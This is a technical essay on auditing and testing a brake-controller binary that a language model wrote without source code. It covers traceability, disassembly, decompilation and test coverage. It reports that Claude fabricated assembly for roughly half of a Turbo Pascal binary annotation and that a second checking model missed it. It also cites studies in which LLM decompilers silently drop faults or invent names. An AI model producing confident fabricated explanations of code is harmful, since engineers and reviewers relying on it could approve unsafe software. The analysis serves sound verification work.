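Manufacturers usually keep the upper levels in a requirements database such as IBM DOORS or Siemens Polarion. Verification Academy's *Intelligent Requirements Traceability for ISO 26262* points out that Part 8 recommends such tools. Each entry contains a requirement's text, identifier, status and links to other entries. Only the last link refers to source code, often just by the name of a file or function. Schlathölter (2026) notes in *ReqToCode* that a developer can delete that function without any warning from the database. He cites a study of 55 practitioners,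 80 percent of whom named cost as the main barrier to traceability.

A version control system such as Git stores every version of the source files, with the author, date and reason for each change. Review tools attach comments and approvals to particular lines. Git can store a binary too, but the differences between two binaries are hard to interpret, because adding one instruction moves everything after it and changes the encoded distance in every jump that crosses it.

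MISRA C is a set of rules for critical C programs that a British motor-industry consortium first published in 1998. One of its directives requires all code to be traceable to documented requirements. It also forbids recursion, for example, and requires a default branch wherever a program chooses between several cases. Checking tools work on source code, and many of the rules concern types, names and comments, which a binary lacks. An analyst could still look for recursion in a binary by working out which functions call each other.

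DWARF, a widely used format for debug information, has a line table that would map the five instructions in this example to line 212. Other entries can give a variable's location at each point in the program. Without them, a reader has to work out from the instructions that register a5 holds the age of the data at address 80004A24 but the code for APPLY at 80004A2C. Compilers that optimise heavily merge lines and remove variables, so the map has gaps. DWARF uses line number 0 for instructions that match no source line.

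A symbol table is simpler. It lists functions and global variables with their addresses and sizes, so it could show where valve_select starts and how many bytes it occupies. It doesn't contain line numbers or units of measurement. The names normally come from the source code, but the rest of the table can be produced without it.

The linker can also write a map, a text report that lists each piece of the program with its address, its size and the file it came from. Engineers use it to check that code is in the intended part of memory and to find out which library added a function. The map is informative only if the program started as separate pieces, because a single block of bytes from a generator appears as one entry.

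Calibration engineers adjust values such as the slip threshold while a test car is running. Their tool reads an A2L file, which lists the variables it can display or change. The entry for the estimated car speed, v_ref, might contain its memory address, its type (a 16-bit whole number), its permitted range and the factor 0.01, which converts the stored centimetres per second into metres per second. The names and factors usually come from the source code or model, and a tool adds the addresses after each build. If engineers rebuild the program but keep the old A2L file, the tool may change the wrong variable.

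### Aviation's rule on object code

DO-178C, the main guidance for aircraft software, has a rule about the step from source to binary. The rule applies at level A, the highest level, where a failure could be catastrophic. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools and services, quotes it as covering any code from a compiler, linker or "other means" that is "not directly traceable to Source Code statements". Developers must do additional verification to establish that such code is correct. LDRA's *Object Code Verification and Objective A7-9* quotes the older DO-178B, which mentioned only the compiler.

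A compiler may add code of this kind to check that an array index is within bounds or to call its own library. Tests that execute every line of source may still miss a branch inside the added code. Executing that code is also not enough, because the rule requires evidence that it is correct.

DO-248C, a companion document, suggests two ways to find the extra code. Developers can study the compiler by compiling small programs that use every relevant language construct and examining the output. The results remain valid as long as the compiler, its settings and the permitted constructs stay the same. Alternatively, developers can examine the actual binary, but they must repeat the examination whenever the source or the settings change.

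Studying a compiler is a large job. AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* (2016) runs to 545 pages and covers one version of one Ada compiler for one type of processor. It lists ordinary loops and the remainder operator among the constructs for additional verification. LDRA's *Object Code Verification Technical Briefing* notes that DO-178C does not require automation, so developers can do the comparison by hand. Tools are also available, including one presented in *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015).

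ISO 26262 has no direct equivalent of this rule. If a manufacturer applied it to the braking program, all 30,000 instructions would need additional verification, because none of them has a source statement. Engineers would also have to examine each new binary from the beginning instead of studying the translation once, because a language model that writes bytes follows no fixed rules.

Aviation also has experience with rebuilding missing records. *Reverse Engineering for Software and Digital Systems* (Romanski, DeWalt and Daniels, 2016), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains how developers can work backwards from code to requirements. The FAA accepts this in principle. Verocel, where Romanski and Daniels worked, rebuilt the evidence for a library of Ada support code, and the FAA approved the library for use up to level A on the Boeing 787.

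Romanski and colleagues warn that misusing the method can conceal faults. Suppose the braking program waited 30 cycles instead of 3 before it restored the pressure. An engineer who derived the requirement from the code would write "300 milliseconds", and the faulty code would satisfy it. To prevent this, the report makes subject experts responsible for confirming that the behaviour is safe. The report's main example starts from source code, which makes it a weaker precedent for a program that has none.

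### What remains without source code

| Link | Without source code |
|---|---|
| Hazard to software requirement | Survives, because both are documents |
| Software requirement to test and result | Survives, if each result identifies the exact binary |
| Software requirement to design unit | Survives only if the generator followed a design and kept the units separate |
| Design unit to source line | Vanishes |
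| Source line to instruction | Vanishes |
| Review comment to changed line | Vanishes |

An engineer could still show that the program passed TC-341 and that this test belongs to H-01, but nobody could look up why the instruction at 80004A20 loads a 2. Extra functionality is the greater worry, because tests derived from requirements check what the program should do. If the binary also released pressure under some condition that no requirement covers, these tests might never create that condition. With a complete upward trace, the unexplained code would stand out even if no test had triggered it.

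The software also becomes harder to change. To shorten the limit from three cycles to two, engineers would have to find the right 2 among all the others in the binary, or regenerate the program and verify it again.

A manufacturer could try to maintain traceability on paper by treating the whole binary as one design unit. Between 130 and 250 requirements would then link to the same 120 kB file. The links would be accurate but wouldn't help an engineer find the code that implements a given requirement. Assessors may not accept this, because ISO 26262 has them consider whether traceability works in both directions, and Electronic Design's *Making ISO 26262 Traceability Practical* (2022) argues that a limited set of connections between requirements and implementation is probably not enough.

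Language models can help recover missing links, but mostly where both ends of the link are text. Schlathölter cites a method by Niu and colleagues that was 98.87 percent accurate at validating links between two levels of automotive requirements. These links don't depend on source code, though at the same accuracy about 3 in 250 would be misjudged.

*Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (2025) found that language models substantially outperformed older text-matching methods at linking documentation to code. But the models' explanations sometimes left out important details, and the study recommends that people review the difficult cases. *R2Code* (2026) warns that methods can produce false links if they never check whether the code's meaning fits the requirement. Both studies use source code, where a name such as `wheel_speed_age` is a strong clue, unlike the register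 name a5.

### What a generator could supply

A generator could write some of the missing records. It could produce a symbol table with the name and start address of every function. It could also list the state variables, which keep their values from one cycle to the next, with their addresses, types and units. Engineers could turn that list into an A2L file, and DWARF can describe the same variables without any source lines.

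The generator could also attach requirement tags to the code, most naturally to each block, a run of instructions that the processor always executes from start to finish. The five instructions above form two blocks, because the branch at 80004A24 ends one, and both would have the tag SWR-87. If blocks averaged six instructions, the program would have about 5,000 blocks, or 20 to 40 per requirement. Many blocks would need several tags. A division routine, for example, might serve dozens of requirements.

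A provenance record would describe how the binary was produced, including the model's version and settings, the full prompt, the version of the specification, and a hash of the binary (a short fingerprint computed from its bytes). If engineers later found that one model version mishandled stale data, they could look up every program it had written. They could also use the record to check whether earlier evidence about the tool applies to the same version and use. The record would not explain any particular instruction or guarantee that engineers could regenerate the same binary.

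These records would be less trustworthy than a compiler's. A compiler uses the same internal table to place v_ref at an address and to write that address into the debug information, so the two normally agree. A language model generates the name as part of its output, and the name may fit the instructions or only be one that programs of this kind usually contain.

### Why a tag needs an independent check

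Panda (2026), in *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development*, tested requirement tags on programs written by language models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote Python programs for 20 tasks and GLM-5-turbo for 50, and in one version of the experiment each model had to tag every non-trivial line with a requirement identifier. Panda then added code that no requirement called for, such as extra functions. The additions broke nothing, so the functional tests did not catch them. A simple program that looked for identifiers that were not in the specification caught 86.4 percent of them in Claude's programs and 88.0 percent in GLM's. It raised no false alarms in 210 checks of correct programs.

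We can learn little from these figures about wrong tags, because Panda never put a valid identifier on the wrong code. The added code had invented identifiers such as REQ-099.1.1, which a comparison of two lists is bound to find. In the Claude study, the check missed additions that had no identifier, but a second check for untagged lines could catch those. The tags also had a drawback, because programs from separate runs were less alike when the models had to write tags. For Claude, the average similarity fell from 0.745 to 0.535 on a scale where 1 means identical.

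In the braking program, a wrong tag could be hard to notice. SWR-87 depends on a counter that goes up each cycle and returns to zero when fresh data arrives. If the generator implemented the requirement incorrectly, it might reset the counter in every cycle. Each block could still have the tag SWR-87, which matches a real requirement, but the counter would never reach three, so the program would never restore the pressure.

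Schlathölter calls tags in comments "unverified strings" and proposes using a tool to turn each requirement into a named element of the programming language, which developers refer to in their code and tests. When someone withdraws the requirement, the compiler first issues warnings, and later the program fails to build. This catches misspelled and outdated tags, and a separate program could do the same for a binary with a tag file. Neither check could detect the faulty counter, because SWR-87 would still exist.

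Generators can also leave out a condition. *TraceDev* (2026) describes generated code that followed the main steps of a task but omitted the condition that the user had to be logged in first. Similarly, generated code in a brake controller might handle stale data correctly at the front wheels but not at the rear. A tag file could still show SWR-87 as implemented. Engineers can expose such gaps by splitting the requirement into one for each wheel and testing each separately.

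Stronger checks use the binary. If TC-341 is the test for SWR-87, a processor simulator can record whether the test executes the tagged blocks. Engineers can then introduce a fault into a block and repeat the test. Changing the 2 at address 80004A20 to 20 would delay the response from the 3rd cycle to the 21st, so TC-341 should fail. If it still passed, either the tag would be wrong or the test would be too weak. If tests for other requirements also failed, the block would probably need more tags.

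Engineers can check variable names in a similar way. In a simulation with the car and all four wheels at a steady 20 m/s, v_ref should settle near 2,000 centimetres per second. But v_ref might be a second copy kept for diagnostics, while the program calculates slip from another address. To rule that out, engineers can overwrite v_ref just as the slip calculation begins and see whether the calculated slip changes.

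Rule-based software can do part of this work. Petrovic and colleagues have a language model list the signals that a piece of source code uses, and a conventional program then checks each one against the car's signal catalogue. The catalogue comes from a separate source, so an invented signal fails the check. Andreasyan and colleagues propose storing the links from requirement to evidence in a structured database and using a language model only to draft entries from it. They consider the risk that a model working alone will invent content unacceptable in certification. They have not tested their proposal.

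NVIDIA's *Applying AI to safety critical product development* (2026) describes a plan in which AI reviewers check software requirements and people oversee both the reviewers and the AI that generates the work. Di Santi's warning about similar models approving the same mistakes also applies to reviewers of tags. It applies too if one model writes the code, the tags and the tests, because a test based on the same misread requirement as the code would pass. Someone else therefore has to write TC-341 from SWR-87, without seeing the binary.

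A block can pass all these checks and still fail to protect the car in some situations. The instruction at 80004A2C stores APPLY as the valve command, but later code in the same cycle could overwrite the command before it reaches the valve. To rule this out, an engineer has to find every other instruction that can write to the address where the command is stored.

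## Reading 30,000 instructions without source code

An engineer needs a readable version of the binary to find every instruction that can overwrite a valve command. Security analysts routinely produce one by reverse engineering when they study malware or old programs whose source code no longer exists. Their tools rely on patterns that most compilers produce. A generator that writes bytes directly may not produce the same patterns, in which case the tools make more mistakes.

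### From bytes to instructions

The audit has to start from the exact bytes that will run in the car. The manufacturer can supply them as a file, or an engineer can read them from the ECU's memory through a debug connector, although many manufacturers lock this connector in production cars. Compiled programs normally come in a format called ELF, which records where each part belongs in memory. A raw copy of the memory lacks these records, so the engineer has to look up the start address in the chip's manual. A wrong start address is easy to overlook because most RISC-V jumps store a distance and still look right, even though the absolute addresses of tables and variables point to the wrong places.

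A disassembler then turns the bytes back into named instructions. It has to separate code from data, because a binary also contains constants such as calibration values, and their bytes look the same as code. On a processor that accepts both two-byte and four-byte instructions, an instruction is four bytes long if its lowest two bits are both 1, and two bytes long otherwise. If the disassembler starts reading an instruction at the wrong byte, it can therefore get the length wrong and misread the next instruction as well.

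Suppose a table ends with the number 19, stored as the bytes 13 00, and the code resumes with 82 80, the two-byte instruction that returns from a function. A disassembler that mistakes the table for code reads 13 00 82 80 as a single four-byte addition whose result the processor discards. The listing then shows this harmless addition and omits the return.

Some disassemblers read straight through the binary and can mistake data for instructions. Recursive disassemblers start at the address where the processor begins after a reset and follow the jumps. They avoid most data but miss code that the program reaches only through an address it computes while running. *SoK: All You Ever Wanted to Know About x86/x64 Binary Disassembly But Were Afraid to Ask* (2020) reports that some recursive tools recovered less than 80 percent of the instructions in PC programs, and that nearly all recovered less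 as the compiler optimised more heavily. At 80 percent, 6,000 of the braking program's 30,000 instructions would be missing from the listing.

RISC-V code should be easier to split into instructions than PC code, because PC instructions vary from 1 to 15 bytes. A manufacturer could simplify this step further by restricting the generator to four-byte instructions. Every instruction would then start at an address that is a multiple of four, but the program would grow from about 90 kB to 120 kB.

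No algorithm can separate code from data correctly in every possible binary. *Adding Compilation Metadata To Binaries To Make Disassembly Decidable* (Engel, Verbeek and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same is true of finding where functions begin, where computed jumps lead and how a function divides up its memory. The build tools have all this information when they make the binary, so Engel and colleagues save it in an extra section of the file, which is about 17 percent of the size of DWARF debug information. They tested the method by disassembling C and C++ programs using only the binary and this section, then rebuilding them. The rebuilt programs passed the same tests as the originals.

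Their tool gets its answers from a compiler and linker. A section written by a language model would need an independent check, just as the model's requirement tags would. Engineers can do part of this check by running the program in a simulator, since every address the processor executes should appear in the section as the start of an instruction.

### Functions and jumps

Once the instructions are in place, tools group them into functions and draw a control-flow graph, a map of the blocks of instructions and the jumps between them. They find functions mainly by looking for calls. A RISC-V call jumps to the function and saves the return address, normally in register ra. The function returns by jumping to that address.

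RISC-V's *Register Convention* also assigns uses to the other registers. A caller passes inputs in a0 to a7, and any function may overwrite t0 to t6. A function that uses s0 to s11 must restore them before it returns. If a function reads a0 and a1 before it writes to them, an auditor can conclude that it takes at least two inputs.

The processor doesn't enforce this convention. Compilers follow it so that separately compiled pieces can work together, but a generator that writes the whole program at once doesn't need it. It could keep the car's estimated speed in s5 permanently and return from functions through t2. A tool might then mistake returns for computed jumps and merge neighbouring functions, and the auditor would have to work out the inputs again at every call. *SoK: Are LLMs Reliable at Source Code Recovery?* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists non-standard conventions among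 the known causes of failure in reverse-engineering tools. The manufacturer can avoid most of this trouble by requiring the generator to follow the convention.

Computed jumps are harder to rule out. A program with four valve states might keep the addresses of four routines in a table and jump to the one for the current state. An auditor has to find the table and determine its length. Compilers usually put a range check before the jump, which reveals the length. If the generator left out the check because the state can never exceed 3, the disassembler has to guess the length. If it stops one entry short, a whole routine may be missing from the control-flow graph. If it goes too far, it treats data as addresses and disassembles whatever they point to.

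### Hardware addresses, variables and units

The chip's manual is the best guide to a binary without function or variable names. A RISC-V program controls hardware by reading and writing particular addresses. Reading one address might return the time of the last pulse from a wheel sensor, and writing to another might open a valve. The hardware fixes these addresses, so the code generator can't change them. An auditor can look up the address for the front-left outlet valve, find the instruction that opens it, and work backwards to the logic that triggers that instruction.

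This works less well when the valves sit behind a separate driver chip, because commands for all four wheels may pass through the same address and the auditor has to decode the messages to that chip. Some controllers have hardware that copies sensor readings into memory by itself, so no instruction in the program writes the values that the program later reads.

The auditor has to infer what the variables mean from this hardware. If a memory location always receives a value derived from the front-left sensor, it probably holds that wheel's speed. The auditor then has to work out the unit from the arithmetic. Suppose the sensor produces 48 pulses per turn, the tyre's circumference is 2 metres and the timer ticks a million times a second. The speed in hundredths of a km/h is then 15,000,000 divided by the number of ticks between pulses. For centimetres per second, the constant would be about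 4,166,667. Finding one of these constants in the binary identifies the unit only if the auditor knows the sensor's pulse count and the tyre's circumference.

### A slip routine with two wrong bits

Suppose the auditor reaches these five instructions on a 32-bit core. The auditor already knows that a0 holds v_ref, the estimated car speed, and a1 holds v_wheel, both in hundredths of a km/h.

```
sub   t0, a0, a1        subtract a1 from a0, put the result in t0
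slli  t0, t0, 10        shift t0 left by 10 bits, multiplying it by 1024
divu  t0, t0, a0        divide t0 by a0
li    t1, 205           put the number 205 in t1
bgeu  t0, t1, release   if t0 is at least t1, jump to the release code
```

This is the slip formula with a scale of 1,024 instead of 1,000, probably because a shift is faster than a multiplication. The limit of 205 corresponds to 20 percent slip. With the car at 20 km/h, v_ref is 2,000. A wheel at 15.99 km/h gives 401 × 1024 / 2000, which the processor rounds down to 205, so the program releases the pressure. A wheel at 16 km/h gives 204, and the program leaves the pressure unchanged. The routine appears to be correct.

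If the wheel turns slightly faster than the estimate, at 20.10 km/h, the subtraction gives −10, and the shift turns this into −10,240. The "u" in divu stands for unsigned, which means the instruction treats the same 32 bits as a number that can't be negative, in this case 4,294,957,056. The division therefore gives 2,147,478, or a slip of about 210,000 percent, and the program releases the brake on a wheel that isn't slipping.

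The signed instruction, div, rounds towards zero and gives −5. The branch has to be signed as well:

| Division | Branch | Value compared with 205 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| divu | bgeu | 2,147,478 | Release |
| divu | bge | 2,147,478 | Release |
| div | bgeu | −5, treated as 4,294,967,291 | Release |
| div | bge | −5 | Pressure unchanged |

Each error is a difference of one bit. The bytes B3 D2 A2 02 encode the unsigned division and B3 C2 A2 02 the signed one. If the release code starts 32 bytes after the branch, the bytes are 63 F0 62 02 for bgeu and 63 D0 62 02 for bge. In this case, correcting only one of the two instructions leaves the car's behaviour unchanged, so an engineer who corrected only the division might conclude that it was not the cause.

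The routine also fails at a standstill, when v_ref is zero. RISC-V's *divu* (2024) specifies that unsigned division by zero returns the largest unsigned value, 4,294,967,295 on this core. The program would therefore release the brakes of a stationary car while the driver was pressing the pedal. RISC-V's *Signed division* (2024) specifies that signed division by zero returns −1, so the corrected routine would happen to leave the pressure unchanged.

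In both cases the program continues without an error, as in the first slip example. RISC-V's designers considered using a trap, which interrupts a program after an error, but decided against it. One reason, according to the RISC-V specification, is that a programming language that needs an error can add one with a single extra branch instruction. There is no warning if a generator omits that branch.

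Whether a wheel's speed can exceed v_ref depends on how code elsewhere in the program calculates v_ref, so the auditor can't decide how dangerous these five instructions are without reading that code too. If the program always uses the fastest current wheel speed as v_ref, the subtraction never gives a negative number, and only the standstill fault remains. If it averages the four wheel speeds, the outer wheels exceed v_ref in every bend, and the subtraction gives a negative number.

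### The time an audit takes

One pass through the program would take 300 hours at an assumed rate of 100 instructions an hour, 600 hours at 50, or 150 hours at 200. Rates for inspecting machine code are hard to find. Common guidance for source code is 100 to 200 lines an hour, so the equivalent 3,000 to 6,000 lines of C would take 15 to 60 hours. An instruction does less than a line of C, but the reader of a binary also has to work out what each register holds.

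Inspectors tire, so the usual advice is to stop after about two hours. With two sessions a day, the 300-hour pass would take 75 working days. At $100 an hour, it would cost $30,000, or 3 cents per car if the manufacturer sold a million cars, so cost isn't the main obstacle.

The result may not last, however. Each time the manufacturer regenerated the program, even for a small change, the 300 hours could start again.

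Readers also miss errors. If the program contained 30 wrong instructions, as estimated earlier, a reader who noticed 80 percent of them would miss six. A second, equally careful reader might reduce that to one or two, but only if the two tended to miss different errors, and both could easily overlook the same "u".

### Faults that no single line contains

Some faults involve only correct instructions. Suppose each pulse from a wheel sensor triggers an interrupt, which makes the processor pause the main loop and run a short routine. The routine adds 1 to a pulse count and stores the time. Once per cycle, the main loop reads the count and then the time, and calculates the wheel's speed from the changes since the last cycle.

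At 50 km/h, the wheel described above produces a pulse every 3 milliseconds, and the loop might find three new pulses in 9 milliseconds. But if another pulse arrives after the loop reads the count and before it reads the time, the loop pairs the old count with the new time. It then calculates three pulses in 12 milliseconds, or 37.5 km/h. The slip appears to be 25 percent, so the program releases the brake on a wheel that isn't slipping.

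The next cycle is worse because the program also counts the missing pulse and gets four pulses in 9 milliseconds, or about 67 km/h. If it uses the fastest wheel's speed as the car's speed, it calculates 25 percent slip at the other three wheels and releases their brakes too. Because it also limits how quickly its estimate of the car's speed can fall, say to 10 m/s², the release lasts about a tenth of a second. Limiting how quickly the estimate can rise would prevent this second error.

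If the two reads are 10 nanoseconds apart, a pulse from any given wheel falls between them about once every 50 minutes of driving at this speed. This matters only if the driver is braking at that moment. A simple fix is to have the main loop block interrupts while it reads both values, or read the count again afterwards and start over if it has changed.

In the listing, the two reads are ordinary load instructions. The interrupt routine may be thousands of instructions away, and nothing marks the two addresses as shared. To find the fault, an auditor needs a list of every address that both the main loop and an interrupt routine use, and then has to consider every point where an interrupt could arrive. Software is better suited to this search than a person is.

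Missed deadlines are hard to spot for a similar reason. A reader can count the instructions on a path, but the time they take also depends on memory delays and on how many interrupts arrive while they run.

### Decompilers

A decompiler goes further than a disassembler and turns instructions into something close to C. Ghidra, a free tool from the US National Security Agency, might show the slip routine like this:

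```
if (0xcc < (uint)((param_1 - param_2) * 0x400) / param_1)
```

The hexadecimal numbers 0xcc and 0x400 are 204 and 1,024, and param_1 and param_2 stand for a0 and a1. The five instructions have become one line, and a reader who knows that the difference can be negative can still see the fault in the word uint, which means unsigned integer. At this rate, 30,000 instructions would become 6,000 lines for the auditor to read.

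*When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski, 2026) tests how faithful such output is. The researchers decompiled 291 functions from open-source libraries, recompiled the results and compared them with the originals on a large set of automatically generated inputs. Ghidra's output compiled for 75 percent of the functions and matched the original on every input for 74 percent. Most of its failures were therefore visible, because the code didn't compile.

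### Language models that rewrite the program

Language models can turn decompiler output into cleaner C with sensible names. Liu and colleagues found that this made the code easier to compile but less faithful. With LLM4Decompile, a model trained for the task, 90 percent of functions compiled, compared with 75 percent for Ghidra, but only 62 percent matched the original, compared with Ghidra's 74 percent.

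Across three older collections of functions that come with tests, 4.9 percent of the outputs that passed every supplied test still behaved differently from the original function on other inputs. For example, one function handled a narrower final column as a special case. A model merged the fixed and variable column widths into one variable, and the result passed all ten supplied tests because none reached the final column.

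A model can also remove a fault from the version that the auditor reads. When Liu and colleagues decompiled 287 functions with known security flaws, 25 of LLM4Decompile's 183 compilable outputs no longer crashed on inputs that crashed the originals. The same could happen to the slip routine. Programmers usually write such a formula with signed numbers, so a model might well do so too. The auditor would then approve correct C while the car ran the faulty binary.

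On the library functions, 53 percent of outputs with an invented field, type or function name diverged, compared with 20 percent of the others. A name counted as invented if it appeared in neither the original source nor the model's input. DeGPT, running on a Qwen model, was more conservative. It edited Ghidra's output in place and kept most of the placeholders, and it matched the original for 69 percent of functions, close to Ghidra's own score.

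Kohli and colleagues compared eight methods of recovering C from compiled code, including code for RISC-V. They compiled 500 C functions for nine processor types at five optimisation levels, with and without symbols, which gave 45,000 samples. On 64-bit RISC-V, the best method, Agent4Decompile, recovered working C for 61 percent of samples, and the next best for 32 percent. Agent4Decompile repeatedly corrects its output using compiler messages and test results. Across all processors, methods starting from a decompiler's output did far better than those starting from assembly, and success fell as optimisation increased.

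These scores may underestimate the best current systems, because Kohli and colleagues ran the methods that accept any language model, including Agent4Decompile, on a fairly small model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters. The scores may also be too high, since the functions come from a public collection that may have been in the models' training data. All the binaries came from a C compiler. In a separate test on PC binaries, the researchers gave a model programs written in C and other languages and asked for equivalent C. With one round of corrections, it succeeded for 59 percent of C programs but only 29 percent of Fortran programs and 10 percent of Rust programs. Binaries from a generator with its own code patterns could be even harder to decompile.

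Kohli and colleagues' strictest check would also be of little help. They recompiled the recovered C with the original compiler and settings and compared the result byte by byte with the original binary. A match is strong evidence that the C is faithful, and Agent4Decompile achieved one for 23 percent of the RISC-V samples. The braking program never passed through a compiler, so even perfectly recovered C would be unlikely to compile to the same bytes.

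### Language models that explain the program

In *Asm2SrcEval*, Hamedi, Jelodar and colleagues (2025) had five small models translate about 700 assembly samples into C++ and scored the output by its resemblance to the real source. The best scores, out of 1, were 0.092 on BLEU, which counts shared short sequences of words, and 0.468 on ROUGE-L, which counts shared words in the same order. They conclude that the larger models were more accurate, but in their results the smallest model had the highest ROUGE-L score and a 7-billion-parameter model had the lowest BLEU score.

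Such scores are of little use in a safety audit because Hamedi and colleagues did not run the translations. A correct translation would score badly if it used different variable names, while a translation of the slip routine with one wrong number type would score almost perfectly.

*C-ing Clearly* (Poncu, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to train models to explain assembly better. A language model wrote example explanations using both the assembly and the matching C. The researchers then trained models on the assembly and the explanations, without the C. GPT-4o, judging pairs of explanations, preferred this method in 57 percent of comparisons with a model whose training examples came from assembly alone.

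The study also tested whether the models could name security flaws in assembly, using F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of flaws found with the share of reports that are right. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 3.08 to 12.78 with the best version of the method. Qwen2.5 14B rose from 4.0 to 24.0, but it reached 21.8 with training examples from assembly alone, so the C source added only a small part of that gain. At 24.0, Qwen found less than a quarter of the flaws, and about three quarters of its reports were wrong. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones probably do better.

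### The Turbo Pascal annotation

Newer models can still produce a convincing explanation of code that doesn't exist. In March 2026, the software developer Simon Willison asked Claude to explain the binary of Turbo Pascal 3.02A, a 1980s programming tool that, at 39,731 bytes, is less than half the size of the braking program. Claude produced an interactive page that divided the binary into 17 labelled segments, with assembly and extensive notes (Willison, 2026, *Turbo Pascal 3.02A, deconstructed*). Willison had a second model, GPT-5.4, check the files for obvious inventions. GPT-5.4 found none, and Willison published the page on 20 March, noting that the stakes were low.

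A reader on the forum Hacker News who knew assembly then examined the notes. One routine saved and restored a register for no reason, which a competent programmer would not have done. The reader searched the binary for the bytes of an instruction in the same passage and did not find them. Another instruction would have left the program's stack misaligned. Willison gave these criticisms to Claude, which agreed that it had invented the assembly for roughly half of the binary. He added a correction headed "Turns out it's hallucinated slop" on 24 March.

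A simple program could have caught these fabrications by comparing every quoted instruction with the bytes at its address. That check would have provided much better evidence than the second model's approval. A manufacturer should run it on any explanation a model writes, and require an explanation for every instruction so that the model can't skip the difficult parts.

The byte comparison can't catch a wrong explanation of real instructions. A model could quote the five lines of the slip routine exactly and add that they release the brake when slip reaches 20 percent. Every byte would match, but the explanation would be wrong for a wheel that turns faster than v_ref. An engineer could expose the error by running the five instructions with v_ref at 2,000 and v_wheel at 2,010. The processor jumps to the release code, which it wouldn't do if the explanation were correct.

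## What testing the finished binary can show

Engineers can run a binary without understanding it, so most of the tests that manufacturers already use on brake controllers don't need source code. Every test needs inputs and an oracle, a way to decide whether the output is correct. The oracle is often harder to provide, because someone has to know what the brakes should do in each situation.

### Six kinds of test

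| Test | What goes in | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation | The binary and invented sensor readings | Valve commands that an engineer worked out from the requirements |
| Randomised testing | Large numbers of random driving situations | Rules that must always hold, or a reference model |
| Back-to-back comparison | The same readings for the binary and a reference model | Agreement between the two |
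| Hardware-in-the-loop testing | Electrical signals from a simulated car to the real ECU | Limits on stopping distance, wheel lock and response time |
| Fault injection | A cut wire, a lost message or a flipped bit | The safe reaction in the requirements |
| Track testing | A real car, driver and road surface | Measured stopping distance and stability |

An instruction-level emulator is a program that runs the binary on an ordinary computer, carrying out each instruction as the RISC-V processor would. When the binary reads a sensor's address, the emulator supplies a value from the test. Engineers can stop the emulator after any instruction and inspect every register.

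This control over timing helps with the interrupt fault described earlier, which appears only when a wheel pulse arrives between two particular reads. Engineers can repeat one cycle 30,000 times and make the pulse arrive one instruction later each time. At 100 million instructions a second, this takes 9 seconds for each wheel and starting state. But many emulators don't reproduce memory delays, so they can't show whether the real processor would miss its 10-millisecond deadline. They also depend on a description of the sensors and valves that may be wrong.

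Randomised testing reaches situations that a person would not think of, as in Di Santi's tests of pricing programs. Random sensor readings alone are a poor input for a brake controller. A wheel can't go from 0 to 200 km/h in 10 milliseconds, so a sensible program would reject that reading before the ABS logic ran. A better test randomises the driver's actions and the road, and lets a simulated car produce the readings. It can still miss rare coincidences. If a fault appears only when two 16-bit values each take one particular value, random pairs trigger it on average once in 4.3 billion tries. An emulator running 3,300 cycles a second would need 15 days on average to find it. Tools called fuzzers improve the odds by keeping any input that reaches a new branch and trying variations of it.

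A reference model supplies the expected outputs, so engineers don't have to work them out by hand. The model could be a Simulink diagram or a program written by a separate team, and ISO 26262 highly recommends comparing model and code at ASIL D where a model exists. Engineers have to allow for small differences between the two. For example, the slip routine in the previous section releases the brake at 205/1024, or 20.02 percent, so it would sometimes disagree with a model that releases it at exactly 20 percent. A tolerance wide enough to ignore such rounding may also hide a real error.

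The comparison also misses mistakes that both programs share. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that separately written programs fail together more often than chance would suggest because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 percent of driving situations are hard, and each program fails only in a random tenth of those. Each program then fails in 1 situation in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail together in 1 situation in a million, but they actually do so in 1 in 10,000. The comparison still detects a joint failure if the two outputs differ, but two teams that misread a requirement in the same way may well produce the same wrong output.

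Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the real ECU to a computer that simulates the car, tyres and road in real time. The computer sends the ECU pulses like those from wheel sensors, measures the currents the ECU sends to the valves, and calculates how the car would respond. The next pulses reflect that response, so a wrong release of brake pressure affects the rest of the test. This kind of test can reveal missed deadlines, but an hour of simulated driving takes an hour, and the test covers only what the simulation includes. If the simulation leaves out the vibration that a rough road adds to the wheel-speed signal, the test can't show that the program treats vibration as slip.

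Fault injection can use the same equipment. Engineers cut a sensor wire or stop the speed messages, as in test TC-341, and check that the driver's pressure returns within 50 milliseconds. They can also flip bits in an emulator to imitate damaged memory. At four bytes each, 30,000 instructions contain 960,000 bits. If each test covers one second of driving and takes 0.03 seconds to emulate, flipping every bit in turn takes 8 hours. Flipping every pair would take about 440 years, so engineers have to choose which combinations to try.

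Track testing involves no simulation, so it can reveal mistakes in the requirements or the simulation as well as in the program. However, it allows only a small number of tests. A team that made 50 hard stops a day would have only 3,000 after 60 days, and many failures are too dangerous to provoke at high speed.

### Coverage on instructions

Coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Statement coverage is the share of source statements that ran. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that occurred, so an if-statement is fully covered only after the tests have taken both branches. MC/DC is stricter because it also covers each condition within a decision.

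Engineers can measure test coverage of a binary by counting the instructions that have run, instead of source statements, and checking whether each conditional branch has both jumped and not jumped. An emulator can collect this information by recording every address it executes. The count includes code that would not appear in any source statement. If every requirement has a test but 200 instructions have never run, engineers have to find out what those instructions are for. They may be an untested protection or a function that nobody requested. Coverage can therefore partly make up for the missing traceability.

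MC/DC is harder to transfer because it applies to whole decisions, and a binary contains only separate branches. Suppose the program should release a brake if slip is high and the wheel's data is fresh, or if a mechanic's tool commands a release while bleeding the brakes. Three branches could carry this out, skipping any check that no longer matters. The following tests send each branch both ways:

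| Slip high | Data fresh | Mechanic's command | Expected release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |

None of these tests shows that stale data prevents a release. MC/DC would require another test, with high slip, stale data and no command from the mechanic. To know that this test is required, engineers would have to work out from the binary that the three branches form one decision.

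A generator can also produce code without branches. RISC-V has instructions that store the result of a comparison as 1 or 0, and a program can combine several results with ordinary arithmetic. One test then gives full coverage of the decision, even if the decision has five conditions.

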